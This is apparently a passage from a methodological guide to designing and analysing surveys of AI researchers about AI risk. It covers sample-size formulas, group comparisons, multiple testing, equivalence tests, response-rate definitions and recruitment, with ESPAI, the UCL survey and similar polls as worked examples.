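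*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) illustrates the effect of s. Kauk put ESPAI's general question to 241 AI models, and their answers had a standard deviation of only 4.6 points. By the same formula, 21 models would be enough for a 2-point margin. This assumes that the models' answers are independent, which is doubtful, because Kauk thinks they probably reflect the same training data, including published polls of experts.

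A mean changes smoothly when opinions change, and every answer counts towards it, but high answers can raise it a lot. Kauk calculates that the middle 90% of ESPAI's answers ran from 0% to 70%. More than half of the respondents gave less than 10%, so a headline that "AI researchers put the risk at 16%" would mislead readers who took 16% for a typical answer.

The share above a threshold avoids both problems. It doesn't jump like a median, and one person who answers 100% counts no more than one who answers 10%. The organiser can also calculate the sample size with the ordinary formula, without guessing s.

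Its weakness is that somebody has to choose the threshold. If they choose it after seeing the answers, they can pick whichever number makes the better headline, so the choice belongs in the plan that the organisers publish before the survey. The exact wording also matters, because many answers are round numbers. Grace and colleagues describe the same set of percentages as people who gave "a greater than 10% chance" in one passage and "10% or higher" in another. The second must be right, because the median answer to the question about losing control was exactly 10%, and it would have been higher if 51% of respondents had given more than 10%.

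For planning, the best of the three is the share of answers above a threshold announced in advance. The median is still useful in the results if its interval and the quartiles appear beside it. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania gives the quartiles of the December 2024 answers as 1%, 10% and 25%. These show a disagreement that the median alone would hide, though Hanania overstates it in concluding that the field cannot agree on anything.

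A larger sample would narrow the margin of error around a summary of the answers, but it would not reduce the disagreement among respondents. Grace and colleagues make this point about their survey's forecasts of when machines will outperform humans at every task. The confidence interval around the combined forecast was narrower in 2023 than in 2022, but only because more people had answered.

Even the median is uncertain when a group is very small. For the 15 existential risk specialists in the 2022 forecasting tournament, the rank formula gives an interval from about the 4th to the 11th answer, which covers more than half of the group. The tournament's organisers instead used bootstrapping. They drew many new samples at random from the existing answers, allowing repeats, and recorded how much the median varied. For the AI experts, whose median was 3%, the interval ran from 0.49% to 10%,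 a twentyfold range.

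## Setting the sample size for comparing groups

People often want to use these surveys to compare groups, for example to find out whether company staff worry less about AI than academics do. A comparison needs more answers than a single estimate because chance affects the percentages in both groups. If 385 people answer in each of two groups, each percentage has a margin of error of about 5 points, but the difference between the two percentages has a margin of about 7.

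A survey can show a gap between groups that in fact agree, or miss a gap that exists. The organiser limits false alarms by choosing a significance level, the probability of declaring a difference when there is none, usually 5%. They limit missed differences by choosing the power, the probability of detecting a difference of a given size if it exists, usually 80%. Gan (2025), in *Impact of Sample Size and Its Estimation in Medical Research*, points out that these conventions put more weight on avoiding false alarms than on avoiding misses. This weighting comes from fields such as drug testing, and an organiser who is concerned about missing a real disagreement can choose 90% power instead.

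The organiser also has to choose an effect size, here the smallest difference between the groups worth detecting. A statistician cannot supply this number, because it depends on what readers would do differently if they knew that, say, 40% of one group and 50% of the other wanted AI development to slow down.

### The formula for two percentages

Suppose shares p₁ and p₂ of two large groups hold an opinion, and n people from each group answer. The variances of two independent percentages add up, so the gap between them has a standard error of

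SE = √([p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / n)

If the groups agreed, the gap would fall within 1.96 standard errors of zero in 95% of surveys. Analysts therefore call a gap statistically significant if it is larger than that. A true gap of exactly 1.96 standard errors would pass this line only half the time. To pass it 80% of the time, the true gap has to be 0.84 standard errors larger, because 80% of a bell curve lies above the point 0.84 standard errors below its centre. This gives

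p₁ − p₂ = (1.96 + 0.84) × SE

and squaring both sides and solving for n gives

n per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Comparing 40% with 50% requires 7.84 × (0.24 + 0.25) / 0.01 = 384.2, or 385 people per group. Comparing 30% with 50% requires 7.84 × (0.21 + 0.25) / 0.04 = 90.2, or 91 per group. Gan gets 93 for the second example with a slightly different approximation, but the choice of approximation affects the result much less than the guess about the percentages.

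| True percentages | Answers needed per group |
|---|---|
| 30% and 50% | 91 |
| 40% and 50% | 385 |
| 45% and 50% | 1,561 |
| 5% and 10% | 432 |
| 3% and 5% | 1,502 |

Halving the gap to be detected roughly quadruples the number of answers needed, as Hickey, Grant and colleagues (2018) also note in *Statistical primer*. Raising the power from 80% to 90% would increase the number needed per group from 385 to 515. Even at 80% power, getting 385 answers from each of two groups would take about 5,580 invitations, assuming the same response rate and share of working addresses as in ESPAI's 2023 round.

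Organisers can reduce the required sample size by planning a one-sided test, which looks for a difference in one direction only and replaces 1.96 with 1.64 in the formula. *The impact of a multifaceted intervention to reduce potentially inappropriate prescribing*, a hospital study, planned a one-sided test with 229 patients per group to detect a fall from 30% to 20%, where a two-sided test needs 291. A one-sided test is hard to justify in a survey of AI practitioners, because company staff could plausibly be more or less worried than academics.

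### Why the smallest group sets the limit

Often the organiser cannot choose the group sizes, or a reader wants to know what a published survey could have found. Turning the formula round gives the minimum detectable difference for groups of n₁ and n₂ people:

minimum detectable difference = 2.8 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

When both percentages are near 50%, this simplifies to 1.4 × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂).

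*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study led from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The panel included 102 experts from universities and 12 from government. If these were random samples, the minimum detectable difference between the two groups would be 1.4 × √(1/12 + 1/102), or about 43 percentage points, so the study could have revealed only a very large disagreement between them.

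Adding more university experts would hardly have helped. Doubling their number to 204 would have lowered the figure from 43 points to 42, and even an unlimited number would have left it at 40. Doubling the number of government experts to 24 would have lowered it to 32. The panel members also rated only the risks they knew about, so the groups were even smaller for most questions. For example, 34 of the 272 experts claimed expertise in environmental harm, and if government's share of those 34 was the same as its share of the whole panel, about two of them worked in government.

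Small groups also make statistically significant differences look larger than they are. Suppose that 40% of government experts and 60% of university experts held some opinion. A survey with answers from 12 government experts and 102 university experts would have only a 27% chance of finding a significant gap. The observed gap would have to reach about 29 points to be significant, so every significant result would overstate the true gap of 20 points by roughly 45% or more.

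The remedy is to oversample the small group, which means inviting a larger share of it than of the others. The invented figures below are for a field where 90% of researchers work at universities and 10% at companies, and where the organiser can collect at most 400 answers.

| University answers | Company answers | Minimum detectable difference | Effective sample size for the whole field |
|---|---|---|---|
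| 360 | 40 | 23 points | 400 |
| 300 | 100 | 16 points | 357 |
| 200 | 200 | 14 points | 244 |

The last column shows the drawback of oversampling. To describe the whole field, the organiser has to give each company answer less weight, which wastes some of the information collected. The middle row looks like the best compromise, since it gives most of the improvement in the comparison and loses little overall precision. Oversampling also requires enough people to invite. If the field has 1,000 company researchers and 10% respond, the organiser can get 100 company answers but not 200.

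### What a survey of 111 experts could detect

Severin Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* compared AI safety researchers with academics and with engineers and researchers in industry. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, and 111 answered. Most of the safety researchers came from the Cambridge fellowship programme where Field was doing the study. Respondents rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), read one of four short texts, and rated the statements again. Before the reading, the groups' average ratings differed most on these five statements.

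| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing machine learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Some AIs may have a welfare that we should care about | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |

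For average ratings, the minimum detectable difference is 2.8 × s × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂), where s is the standard deviation of the ratings, about 1.2 in this survey. Field gives the group sizes as 10 safety researchers, 73 academics and 18 people in industry. Between safety researchers and academics, the smallest gap the survey could detect is about 1.1 points on the rating scale, or 47 percentage points in the share of people who agree with a statement.

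The groups behind these averages were probably smaller. The average of ten whole-number ratings has at most one decimal place, so it cannot be 1.86. All the published averages fit groups of 7, 55 and 14. With 7 safety researchers and 55 academics, the minimum detectable difference rises to 1.3 rating points, or 56 percentage points.

The safety researchers' scores on the first two statements differ from the academics' by 1.7 and 1.6 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation even with seven people. The way those seven entered the sample is a bigger problem, because fellows of one programme may share views that safety researchers elsewhere do not hold, and no significance test can correct for that.

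The survey provides much weaker evidence on whether industry and academia disagree. Their averages differ by at most 0.43 points on any of the nine statements, but with groups of 14 and 55, the survey could reliably detect only a gap of about 1 point. Detecting a half-point gap would take about 91 people in each group.

These calculations use the group sizes and the spread of the ratings, but not the gaps that Field found. Some analysts instead put the observed gap into a power formula after the survey and report the result as the study's power. Gan advises against this because that figure can be calculated from the p-value, the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if the groups agreed. It therefore adds no information beyond the p-value, and it is nearly always low when the gap was not significant.

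### When a small gap is significant

The UCL survey has the opposite problem, in that it was large enough to detect small differences between groups. O'Donovan and colleagues classified 3,718 written answers to the question about respondents' main worry. Hype, meaning exaggerated claims about AI, was named by 7% of researchers in firms and 4% of the others (p = 0.00002). At most 23% of respondents worked in firms, or about 855 of those who wrote an answer. Comparing a group of about that size with the rest, the survey could detect a gap of roughly 2.4 points in a worry that 5% of people named.

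The gap of 3 points is therefore probably real, but knowing where a researcher works does little to predict whether they named hype, since 93% of those at firms and 96% of those at universities did not. Answers differed more by opinion about artificial general intelligence (AGI) than by employer. Hype was the main worry of 10% of those who rejected the idea that AGI is inevitable and 2% of those who accepted it.

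Other differences between sectors were also modest. Among researchers in firms, 9% worried about jobs, compared with 7% of the rest. About 2% of university researchers worried about the environment, and almost nobody in firms did. Researchers in firms were more likely to think that the public worries too much about AI's risks. A headline that "industry and academia are divided over AI" would be hard to defend with these figures, however small the p-values.

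### Simulating skewed answers

The formulas above suit percentages and ratings, but not the bunched, skewed answers that people give about the probability of extinction. Simulation lets an organiser estimate the power for any pattern of answers:

1. Write down a plausible set of answers for one group, ideally real ones from an earlier survey.
2. Alter them to create a second group that differs by the smallest amount worth detecting.
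3. Draw random answers from both sets at the planned group sizes, run the planned test, and record whether the result is significant.
4. Repeat the draw at least 1,000 times. The share of significant results is the power.
5. Change the group sizes until the power reaches 80%.

Suppose the organiser expects these invented answers.

| Answer | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 30% of people | 20% of people |
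| 5% | 22% | 20% |
| 10% | 18% | 20% |
| 40% | 30% | 40% |

A t-test comparing the means (15.2% and 19.2%) needs about 280 people per group for 80% power. Comparing the shares who answered 10% or more takes about 270, and a rank-sum test takes only about 220. The rank-sum test puts all the answers in order and checks whether one group's tend to rank higher, so it doesn't matter how far the highest answers are from the rest. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) uses this test to compare AI researchers' forecasts of when AI will have subjective experience with those of the public.

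Another test would sometimes be better than the rank-sum test. If the groups differed only in how high their most worried members' answers were, a comparison of means might need fewer respondents to detect the difference. The organiser can try several tests in the simulation, but must choose one before seeing the real answers. The simulation can also include groups of unequal size and people who skip the question, which the simple formulas ignore.

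### Testing many differences at once

At a significance level of 5%, an analyst who compares two identical groups on 20 independent questions has a 64% chance of finding at least one significant difference. Surveys of AI practitioners often contain dozens of questions and several ways to divide the respondents, so false positives can easily accumulate.

O'Donovan and colleagues sorted the written worries into 51 categories and tested them against five characteristics, including gender, sector and belief that AGI is inevitable. That allows up to 255 tests. If none of the characteristics made any difference, about 13 of the tests would still be significant at the 5% level.

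The simplest protection is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 255 tests, a result would need a p-value below about 0.0002. The published value for hype, 0.00002, is well below that threshold, but the paper gives the same p-value for two other comparisons, about privacy and the environment, which may be a copying error. The rounded percentages for hype suggest a value of about 0.0003 at best, which would narrowly miss the threshold.

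*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* uses the Holm–Bonferroni method, which protects against false positives as well as the standard Bonferroni correction does but misses fewer real differences. The analyst sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/m, where m is the number of tests, then the next smallest with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on until one exceeds its threshold. That p-value and all the larger ones count as not significant.

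Any correction for multiple comparisons increases the number of responses a survey needs. If an organiser plans ten comparisons and tests each at the Bonferroni level of 0.5%, detecting a difference between 40% and 50% takes about 650 people per group instead of 385. It is usually better to plan fewer comparisons. An organiser might name two or three as the main ones, calculate the sample size for those, and treat the rest as exploratory, meaning they can suggest ideas for a later survey but not confirm them.

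Readers can trust that distinction only if the organisers made it in advance. Preregistration means publishing a dated record of the questions, groups and planned tests before collecting or analysing the answers. Without preregistration, an analyst who finds that company staff and academics agree on 19 of 20 questions can write only about the one on which they differ. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* preregistered its analyses and left exploratory ones, such as the effects of age and political views, out of the main text.

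### Why "no significant difference" does not show agreement

Suppose a survey finds that 40% of 50 company researchers and 50% of 50 academics want a slowdown. The difference is not significant (the p-value is about 0.31), but the 95% confidence interval runs from 9 points more support among company researchers to 29 points more among academics. The survey therefore can't distinguish agreement between the groups from a gap of almost 30 points.

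Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, call reporting non-significant results as "no difference" one of the most widespread misreadings in science. They recommend equivalence tests, which check whether the data rule out any gap large enough to matter. The analyst first sets equivalence bounds, for example 5 points in either direction. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, bases these bounds on the smallest effect size of interest, which an organiser also has to judge when choosing a sample size.

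The usual method is to run two one-sided tests. One tests whether the true gap could be as high as the upper bound, and the other whether it could be as low as the lower bound. If both tests reject these possibilities at the 5% level, the groups are statistically equivalent. An easier way to get the same answer is to calculate a 90% confidence interval for the gap and check that all of it lies between the bounds. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test allows a 5% error at one end.

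In the UCL survey, O'Donovan and colleagues report that opinions on training data did not vary significantly between industry and academia. Among respondents in academic roles, 47% thought that AI companies should need explicit permission from creators, compared with 43% in industry. Even if every respondent outside the universities worked in industry, the 90% interval for this 4-point gap would run from about 1 to 7 points. If the sectors count as agreeing only when they differ by less than 5 points, the survey does not show that they agree, because the interval includes larger differences.

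The gap over hype gives the reverse result. Its 90% interval is roughly 1.4 to 4.6 points, so the gap is significantly different from zero, but the whole interval lies within the 5-point bounds. The groups differ, but by less than an analyst who chose those bounds would care about. Someone more interested in relative differences would want tighter bounds, since 7% is nearly twice 4%. Analysts should therefore justify the bounds before they see the results.

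Showing that two groups agree takes at least as many people as showing that they disagree. If half of each group gives a particular answer, a survey needs about 430 responses per group to have an 80% chance of showing that the groups are within 10 points of each other, and about 1,700 per group to show that they are within 5. Few surveys of AI practitioners have two groups that large, so claims that groups agree deserve particular suspicion. Field, for instance, writes that the idea of AI welfare has "similar levels of support across groups", although the safety researchers' average was one point higher than the academics'.

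### When to describe and not test

Some groups are too small or too loosely recruited for any of these methods. Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Experts Disagree on How to Fight AI Disinformation*, surveyed 54 specialists in AI-generated disinformation. They chose 454 people to contact through searches of publications and social networks, and asked them to forward the questionnaire to colleagues, so the number of colleagues who received it is unknown. The team had not preregistered any hypotheses and did not run significance tests, explaining that the study was exploratory and the sample small.

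This was the right decision, particularly for comparisons between professions. The 54 included 21 AI researchers and developers but only about three policymakers and regulators. The formula for percentages near 50% implies that the survey could detect a difference between those two groups only if they were about 86 points apart. Even that figure is doubtful, because the formula is unreliable for a group of three. Gan's rule of thumb is that each group should contain at least five people who hold the opinion and five who do not.

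Descriptions can still be informative. Respondents most often chose government regulation as the most effective remedy (30%), but 15% called it the least effective. For media literacy, 26% called it the most effective and 24% the least. When respondents ranked five remedies from 1 to 5, the average ranks all fell between 2.98 and 3.28, close to the 3 that random ranking would produce. Yet at least 63% rated each remedy 5 or higher out of 7 for effectiveness. These specialists mostly thought that all five could help but disagreed about which should come first. Rankings or ratings alone would not have shown both results.

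In health, respondents rated AI-generated text as a greater threat than video, by 5.80 to 5.13 on a seven-point scale. Loth and colleagues call this pattern "suggestive" because the confidence intervals overlap, but they are less cautious in the article's full title, where they write that experts agree that health and politics "Need Different Solutions". Overlapping intervals are a poor guide here because the same 54 people rated both threats. Subtracting each person's video rating from their text rating would give a more precise comparison, although it would still describe only those 54 people.

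An organiser should plan only to describe the responses if the smallest group is too small to reveal any plausible difference, or if personal contacts largely determined who took part. "Two of the three policymakers" is then more honest than "67% of policymakers", and the reasons people give deserve more space than the percentages. Hickey and colleagues mention that small studies are also useful because later researchers can combine them. That works best if the organisers copy their questions word for word from an existing survey and publish the anonymous answers, though in a group of three even an anonymous answer may be easy to trace.

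## Inviting people and calculating the response rate

Survey organisers usually email people a notice in advance, then an invitation and several reminders, and close the survey on a fixed date. Some also offer payment. ESPAI's organisers did all of this in 2023 and tested the payment with an experiment.

### ESPAI's timetable in 2023

For AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the organisers put 20,066 email addresses in random order. They offered $50 to a pilot group of the first 1,003 people and no payment to a second pilot group of the next 1,003. They waited for the pilot result before inviting the other 18,060.

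| October 2023 | Pilot groups | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| 5th | Advance notice | |
| 10th | | Advance notice |
| 11th | Invitation, with or without $50 | |
| 13th | Reminder | |
| 15th | End of the pilot | Invitation with $50 |
| 17th | | Reminder |
| 18th | Reminder | |
| 20th, 22nd and 23rd | Reminders | Reminders |
| 24th | Survey closes | Survey closes |

Because the offer was assigned at random, a large gap in response rates between the pilot groups would almost certainly be due to the money. Groups of that size were large enough to reliably detect a gap of about 4 percentage points. Grace and colleagues report that the paid group's response rate was substantially higher, and they decided to pay everyone, including the unpaid group. This was fair to the unpaid group, but it ended the experiment after four days. The pilot therefore shows that $50 brings in more quick replies, but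 not how many unpaid people would have answered after five reminders.

Paying researchers the same way in every country is also difficult. Depending on the country, respondents could choose a gift card, a prepaid Mastercard or a donation to one of 15 charities. In some countries only the donation was available, so the $50 was probably a weaker incentive there.

### How much each step helps

The best evidence on raising response rates comes from experiments in other fields. The Cochrane review *Methods to Increase Response to Postal and Electronic Questionnaires* (Edwards et al., 2009) combined 481 postal and 32 electronic trials. *Incentives in Web Studies* (Göritz, 2006) combined 32 experiments on incentives in online surveys. Both report odds ratios, which compare the odds of answering (the number who answer divided by the number who don't) with and without a given step. The last column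 of the table below applies each odds ratio to a survey that would otherwise get a 10% response.

| Step | Type of survey | Odds ratio | 10% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | Postal | 1.87 | 17% |
| Payment up front instead of on completion | Postal | 1.61 | 15% |
| Advance notice | Postal | 1.45 | 14% |
| Reminder | Postal | 1.35 | 13% |
| Any material incentive | Online | 1.19 | 12% |
| Stated deadline | Electronic | 1.18 | 12% |

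Incentives had a much smaller effect online than by post. One likely reason is that a letter can include cash, while an email can usually only promise payment. But few of these experiments offered close to $50 or involved highly paid professionals. The closest evidence on professionals comes from surveys of doctors. *Methodologies for Improving Response Rates in Surveys of Physicians* (VanGeest, Johnson and Welch, 2007) reviewed 66 controlled reports and found that even small payments helped, while token gifts helped much less. Postal and telephone approaches generally worked better than online ones.

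The 2022 ESPAI suggests that reminders greatly increase the response rate. Grace tried invitations with different combinations of logos, and AI Impacts reports a response rate of 8–9% for each combination, compared with about 17% after several reminders. Some of the later respondents would have replied without a reminder, so reminders don't account for the whole increase.

The logos themselves, which included those of Oxford University and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit known for its warnings about AI, seemed to make no difference. However, distinguishing a response rate of 8% from one of 9% would take about 12,200 people per version, nearly three times as many as the organisers contacted in the whole 2022 round. Grace says that this was not a careful experiment. She sent small batches one after another, changed other parts of the invitation at the same time, and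 concentrated on the versions that looked promising. The trial makes a very large effect unlikely, but it could easily have missed a moderate one. Even if two logos produced the same response rate, they could attract people with different opinions.

The evidence on larger payments is weaker still. One critic suggested inviting a random 4,000 people to ESPAI and paying them about $100 each. Grace replied that she had tried $100 the year before and, if anything, it had lowered the response rate. She gave no group sizes or rates in her reply. If the groups were as small as 100 people each, the trial would have reliably detected an increase from 9% only if the rate had risen to about 23% or more. An organiser with the budget could settle the question by offering $50 and $100 to random groups of at least 1,000 and keeping the offers separate until the survey closes.

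There is little good evidence on how long to keep a survey open. ESPAI's main group had nine days to respond in 2023. The UCL survey stayed open for a month, with two reminders and no payment, and had a lower response rate. Keeping a survey open longer therefore doesn't seem to make up for weaker encouragement to respond, although the two surveys differed in other ways too.

### The AAPOR definitions

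To calculate a response rate, an organiser has to decide what counts as an answer and whom to divide by. The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) publishes standard definitions for this. They sort the people on a list into five categories:

- those who gave a complete answer;
- those who gave a partial answer;
- eligible people who did not answer;
- ineligible people, who drop out of the calculation;
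- people whose eligibility is unknown.

The organiser should decide in advance how much of the questionnaire someone must complete to count as a partial respondent. In one set of cut-offs that AAPOR offers as an example, someone who answers 50–80% of the questions is a partial respondent, while someone who answers less than 50% has broken off and counts as a non-respondent.

The general formula is

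response rate = answers / (complete + partial + eligible non-respondents + e × unknown)

where e is the estimated share of the unknown group that is eligible. AAPOR defines six versions, RR1 to RR6, which differ in whether partial answers count in the numerator and in the value of e. Suppose that an organiser invites 1,000 people. In this invented survey, 100 answer completely, 20 answer partially, 50 eligible people decline, and 830 never reply and may or may not be eligible.

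| How the organiser treats the 830 | Complete answers only | Complete and partial answers |
|---|---|---|
| All eligible (e = 1) | RR1: 10% | RR2: 12% |
| 80% eligible (e = 0.8) | RR3: 12% | RR4: 14% |
| None eligible (e = 0) | RR5: 59% | RR6: 71% |

Using the last row here would be unreasonable, because it would mean assuming that everyone who ignored the email was ineligible. RR5 and RR6 are suitable when the organiser knows who is eligible, as with a list of published authors. Nobody then belongs in the unknown group, so RR5 equals RR1 and RR6 equals RR2.

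Researchers also have to decide whether to count authors whose invitations bounced. These authors are still eligible, but they never received the invitation. Excluding them from the denominator gives a response rate that shows how persuasive the invitation was to people who could have received it. Including them gives the share of the whole list that responded, which is more relevant to whether the respondents represent the field.

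A response rate cannot be calculated when nobody knows how many people saw the survey, and reporting no rate is better than guessing that number. *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026) distributed a survey about programming with AI through open channels and received 58 complete responses. It states that it cannot compute a response rate for this reason.

### Why the UCL survey has three response rates

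The UCL team sent 99,516 invitations. O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6%, while Grace reports 4% for the same survey. Both figures are correct, but they are based on different groups of people. The table below uses all invitations sent as the denominator for both this survey and ESPAI's 2023 round.

| Who counts | UCL survey | ESPAI 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone who started | 7,595 (7.6%) | 2,778 (13.8%) |
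| Everyone who finished | 5,318 (5.3%) | about 2,640 (13.2%) |
| Everyone in the final dataset | 4,260 (4.3%) | 2,778 (13.8%) |

For ESPAI, "started" means answering at least one question. The published response rate of 15.0% is the same 2,778 people divided by the 18,459 working addresses. Dividing by all of the roughly 21,800 names collected, including those without an address, would give 12.7%.

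O'Donovan and colleagues label their 7.6% as RR6, which would be right if everyone who started the questionnaire had answered enough to count as a partial respondent. But 30% of those who started did not finish, and some may have left after a question or two. AAPOR's example cut-offs would exclude those people. The 7.6% is best described as the share of invited people who started the questionnaire.

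The drop from 5,318 to 4,260 is more puzzling, because it removes a fifth of the people who apparently finished. The team kept only completed surveys from people who had clicked "yes" on the consent form. Survey software often records people who decline consent as having finished, because it sends them straight to the last page. If that happened here, most of the 1,058 excluded people had declined to take part, and 4.3% is the fairest rate for complete answers.

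When Grace compares ESPAI's 15% response rate with the UCL team's 4%, she divides ESPAI's partial and complete answers by working addresses, but the UCL team's final dataset by all invitations. This makes ESPAI's rate look about three and a half times as high. If both rates are calculated as complete answers divided by all invitations, ESPAI's was between 2.5 and 3.1 times as high, depending on whether the 1,058 are included. ESPAI did considerably better on either measure, but part of the published gap comes from calculating the two rates differently.

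### Estimating eligibility in ESPAI 2024

Portfolio gives ESPAI's 2024 response rate as 10% (2,052 of 19,874, or 10.3%), which includes 472 respondents who were invited by mistake. Counting only the 1,580 eligible respondents gives 8.0%, but this is too low because the denominator still includes ineligible people.

AAPOR's e offers a way out. Among the people who answered, 77% were eligible. If the same was true of the 17,822 who did not, about 13,720 of them were eligible, and the response rate was

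1,580 / (1,580 + 13,720) = 10.3%

The result matches the original rate because the calculation assumes that eligible and ineligible people were equally likely to answer. However, people invited by mistake may have been less interested. If they were half as likely to answer as eligible people, the rate among eligible people was 12.7%. That rate could be as low as 8.1% if every non-respondent was eligible. The organisers could replace this range with an exact figure by checking every invited name against the 2023 proceedings.

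### Is 15% a normal response rate?

Grace argues that ESPAI's 15% response rate is typical or high for a survey of its kind. Her main benchmark is a 2003 analysis by Hamilton, which found a median rate of 26% across 199 surveys and an expected rate of about 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people.

That is a shaky basis for judging a survey of scientists two decades later. Hamilton's analysis was a white paper from a company with an online survey tool, not a study of researchers. The 10% also depends on a pattern across surveys in which larger lists tended to have lower response rates. List size is unlikely to be the cause, since a researcher who receives an email doesn't know how many others received it. Large lists more often consist of strangers, while a short one may contain the organiser's colleagues or customers. If ESPAI's organisers had invited a random tenth of their list,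 they would presumably still have got a response rate of about 15%, but Hamilton's benchmark would have been higher.

The early survey by Müller and Bostrom shows how much the relationship between researchers and the people they invite affects response rates. The response rate was 65% among participants at conferences on artificial general intelligence and 49% among participants at a philosophy conference that Müller had organised. It was only 29% among the most-cited AI authors and 10% among members of a Greek AI association. The overall rate of 31% doesn't show these differences.

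Grace and colleagues also cite a 2009 survey of life scientists about biosecurity, which had a response rate of 15.7%. That is a closer comparison, but it is only one survey. *Response Rates of Online Surveys in Published Research* (Wu, Zhao and Fils-Aime, 2022) reports an average of 44% across 1,071 online surveys in education research. Many of those went to students or teachers with some tie to the organisers, so 44% is probably too high a benchmark for unsolicited emails to strangers.

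Other surveys of AI researchers make better benchmarks. The figures for ESPAI's first round come from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017).

| Survey | Answers counted | Divided by | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI 2016 | 352 | 1,634 authors contacted | 21.5% |
| ESPAI 2022 | 738 | About 4,270 authors contacted | 17% |
| ESPAI 2023 | 2,778 | 18,459 working addresses | 15.0% |
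| ESPAI 2024 | 2,052, before exclusions | 19,874 addresses | 10.3% |
| Survey on AI consciousness, May 2024 | 582 | 9,407 delivered invitations | 6.2% |
| UCL survey, summer 2024 | 7,595 who started | 99,516 invitations | 7.6% |
| Bao and colleagues | 2,352 | Corresponding authors invited | 8% |

By this standard, 15% was a good result in 2023, but ESPAI's response rate fell steadily between 2016 and 2024, by about half overall. The change from two publication venues to six makes the 2022 and 2023 rates harder to compare, and the mistaken invitations do the same for 2023 and 2024. Even so, the 2024 rate is lower than the 13.8% that ESPAI got in 2023 with bounced addresses included.

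*Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, a survey on AI consciousness by Noemi Dreksler and colleagues, invited 10,550 people chosen at random from the list ESPAI had used seven months earlier. It offered the same $50, kept the topic equally vague, and counted anyone who answered the first question as a respondent. Its response rate was still less than half of ESPAI's 15%, so the list and the payment alone can't explain ESPAI's rate. The questionnaire took a median of 30 minutes, about twice as long as ESPAI's, and only 86% of those who started it finished. The list had also begun to age, and 10.8% of the emails bounced, compared with 8% for ESPAI.

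Researchers may also be tired of surveys. An author who published at NeurIPS in both 2022 and 2023 and posted papers on arXiv could have received four invitations in 14 months, from ESPAI in October 2023, Dreksler and colleagues in May 2024, the UCL team in June and ESPAI again in December. Organisers could share a record of whom they have invited and divide potential participants at random between surveys.

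A low response rate can bias a survey's results even when it is typical. If most surveys in a field get responses from a tenth of the people they invite, all of them could be missing the same kind of person.

### How much to reveal in the invitation

ESPAI's 2023 invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk or extinction. The organisers wanted to avoid attracting people who were especially worried about AI, or putting off those who found such worries silly. A participant in *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, an online discussion of the results, doubted that worried people had been three times as likely to respond, partly because the invitation gave them no obvious reason to.

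The concealment was incomplete. The invitation named the organisers' affiliations and linked to earlier rounds of the survey, and four respondents in 2024 mentioned Grace by name in their written answers. People could also look at up to three pages of questions before having to answer any, and the third page mentioned human extinction. AI Impacts estimates that about 15% of those who looked at the questions left without answering any, which in 2023 would have been roughly 490 people. Many probably left before the third page for ordinary reasons such as lack of time.

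The ethical objection is that people can't give informed consent to something they don't know about. A researcher might gladly predict when AI will write a hit song but refuse to contribute to a headline about extinction. They could stop at the extinction question, but ESPAI counts anyone who has answered at least one question as a respondent. On the other hand, the description was accurate but incomplete, answering carries little personal risk, and ethics committees approved both ESPAI and the consciousness survey.

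Organisers can avoid most of the conflict by separating the invitation from the consent form. Dreksler and colleagues sent a neutral email, then showed people written information about the survey, its risks and benefits, and how their data would be handled before asking for consent. An ESPAI-style survey could use the information page to name its main topics, including catastrophic risks, and its organisers and funders. Some people would leave after reading the page, perhaps because of their opinions about AI risk, but the organisers could count them. If the invitation included these details, the same people would delete the email, and the organisers could not distinguish them from people who never opened it.

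## Reaching policy professionals and AI company staff

Lists of published authors miss company engineers who don't publish and civil servants who draft AI regulation. Companies and security agencies rarely reveal who works for them, so no public list includes all these people. The groups are also small, so an organiser can't make up for a poor response by inviting more people. Assistants and press officers may read the invitation first and delete it. Many employers want to approve what their staff say about work, and someone who criticises a company's safety record may fear that colleagues will recognise the answer. Mauro (2026), in *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, quotes Bridget Williams of the Forecasting Research Institute as saying that her organisation had found US national security staff very difficult to reach.

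Organisers have several ways around these obstacles, and each relies on a different assumption.

| Method | How it works | What it assumes | What the answers can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff directory | Invite everyone listed, or a random selection | The directory is current, and people who ignore the invitation think like those who answer | Estimates for the people listed |
| Professional association | Invite members or people who attend its events | The same, and for wider claims, that members think like non-members | Estimates for members |
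| Quotas | Decide how many answers each group should provide, and recruit until each group is full | Within each group, people who are easy to recruit think like the rest | Rough comparisons, without a valid margin of error |
| Referral chain ("snowball") | Ask each respondent to suggest others | For any wider claim, that acquaintances of the first respondents are typical | Descriptions of the people reached |
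| Respondent-driven sampling | Let respondents pass on coded invitations, and weight answers by number of contacts | People recruit at random among their contacts, and the contacts form one connected network | Approximate estimates for the network |
| Closed panel | Check and enrol members once, then survey them repeatedly | People who join and stay think like those who don't | Changes of opinion among members |
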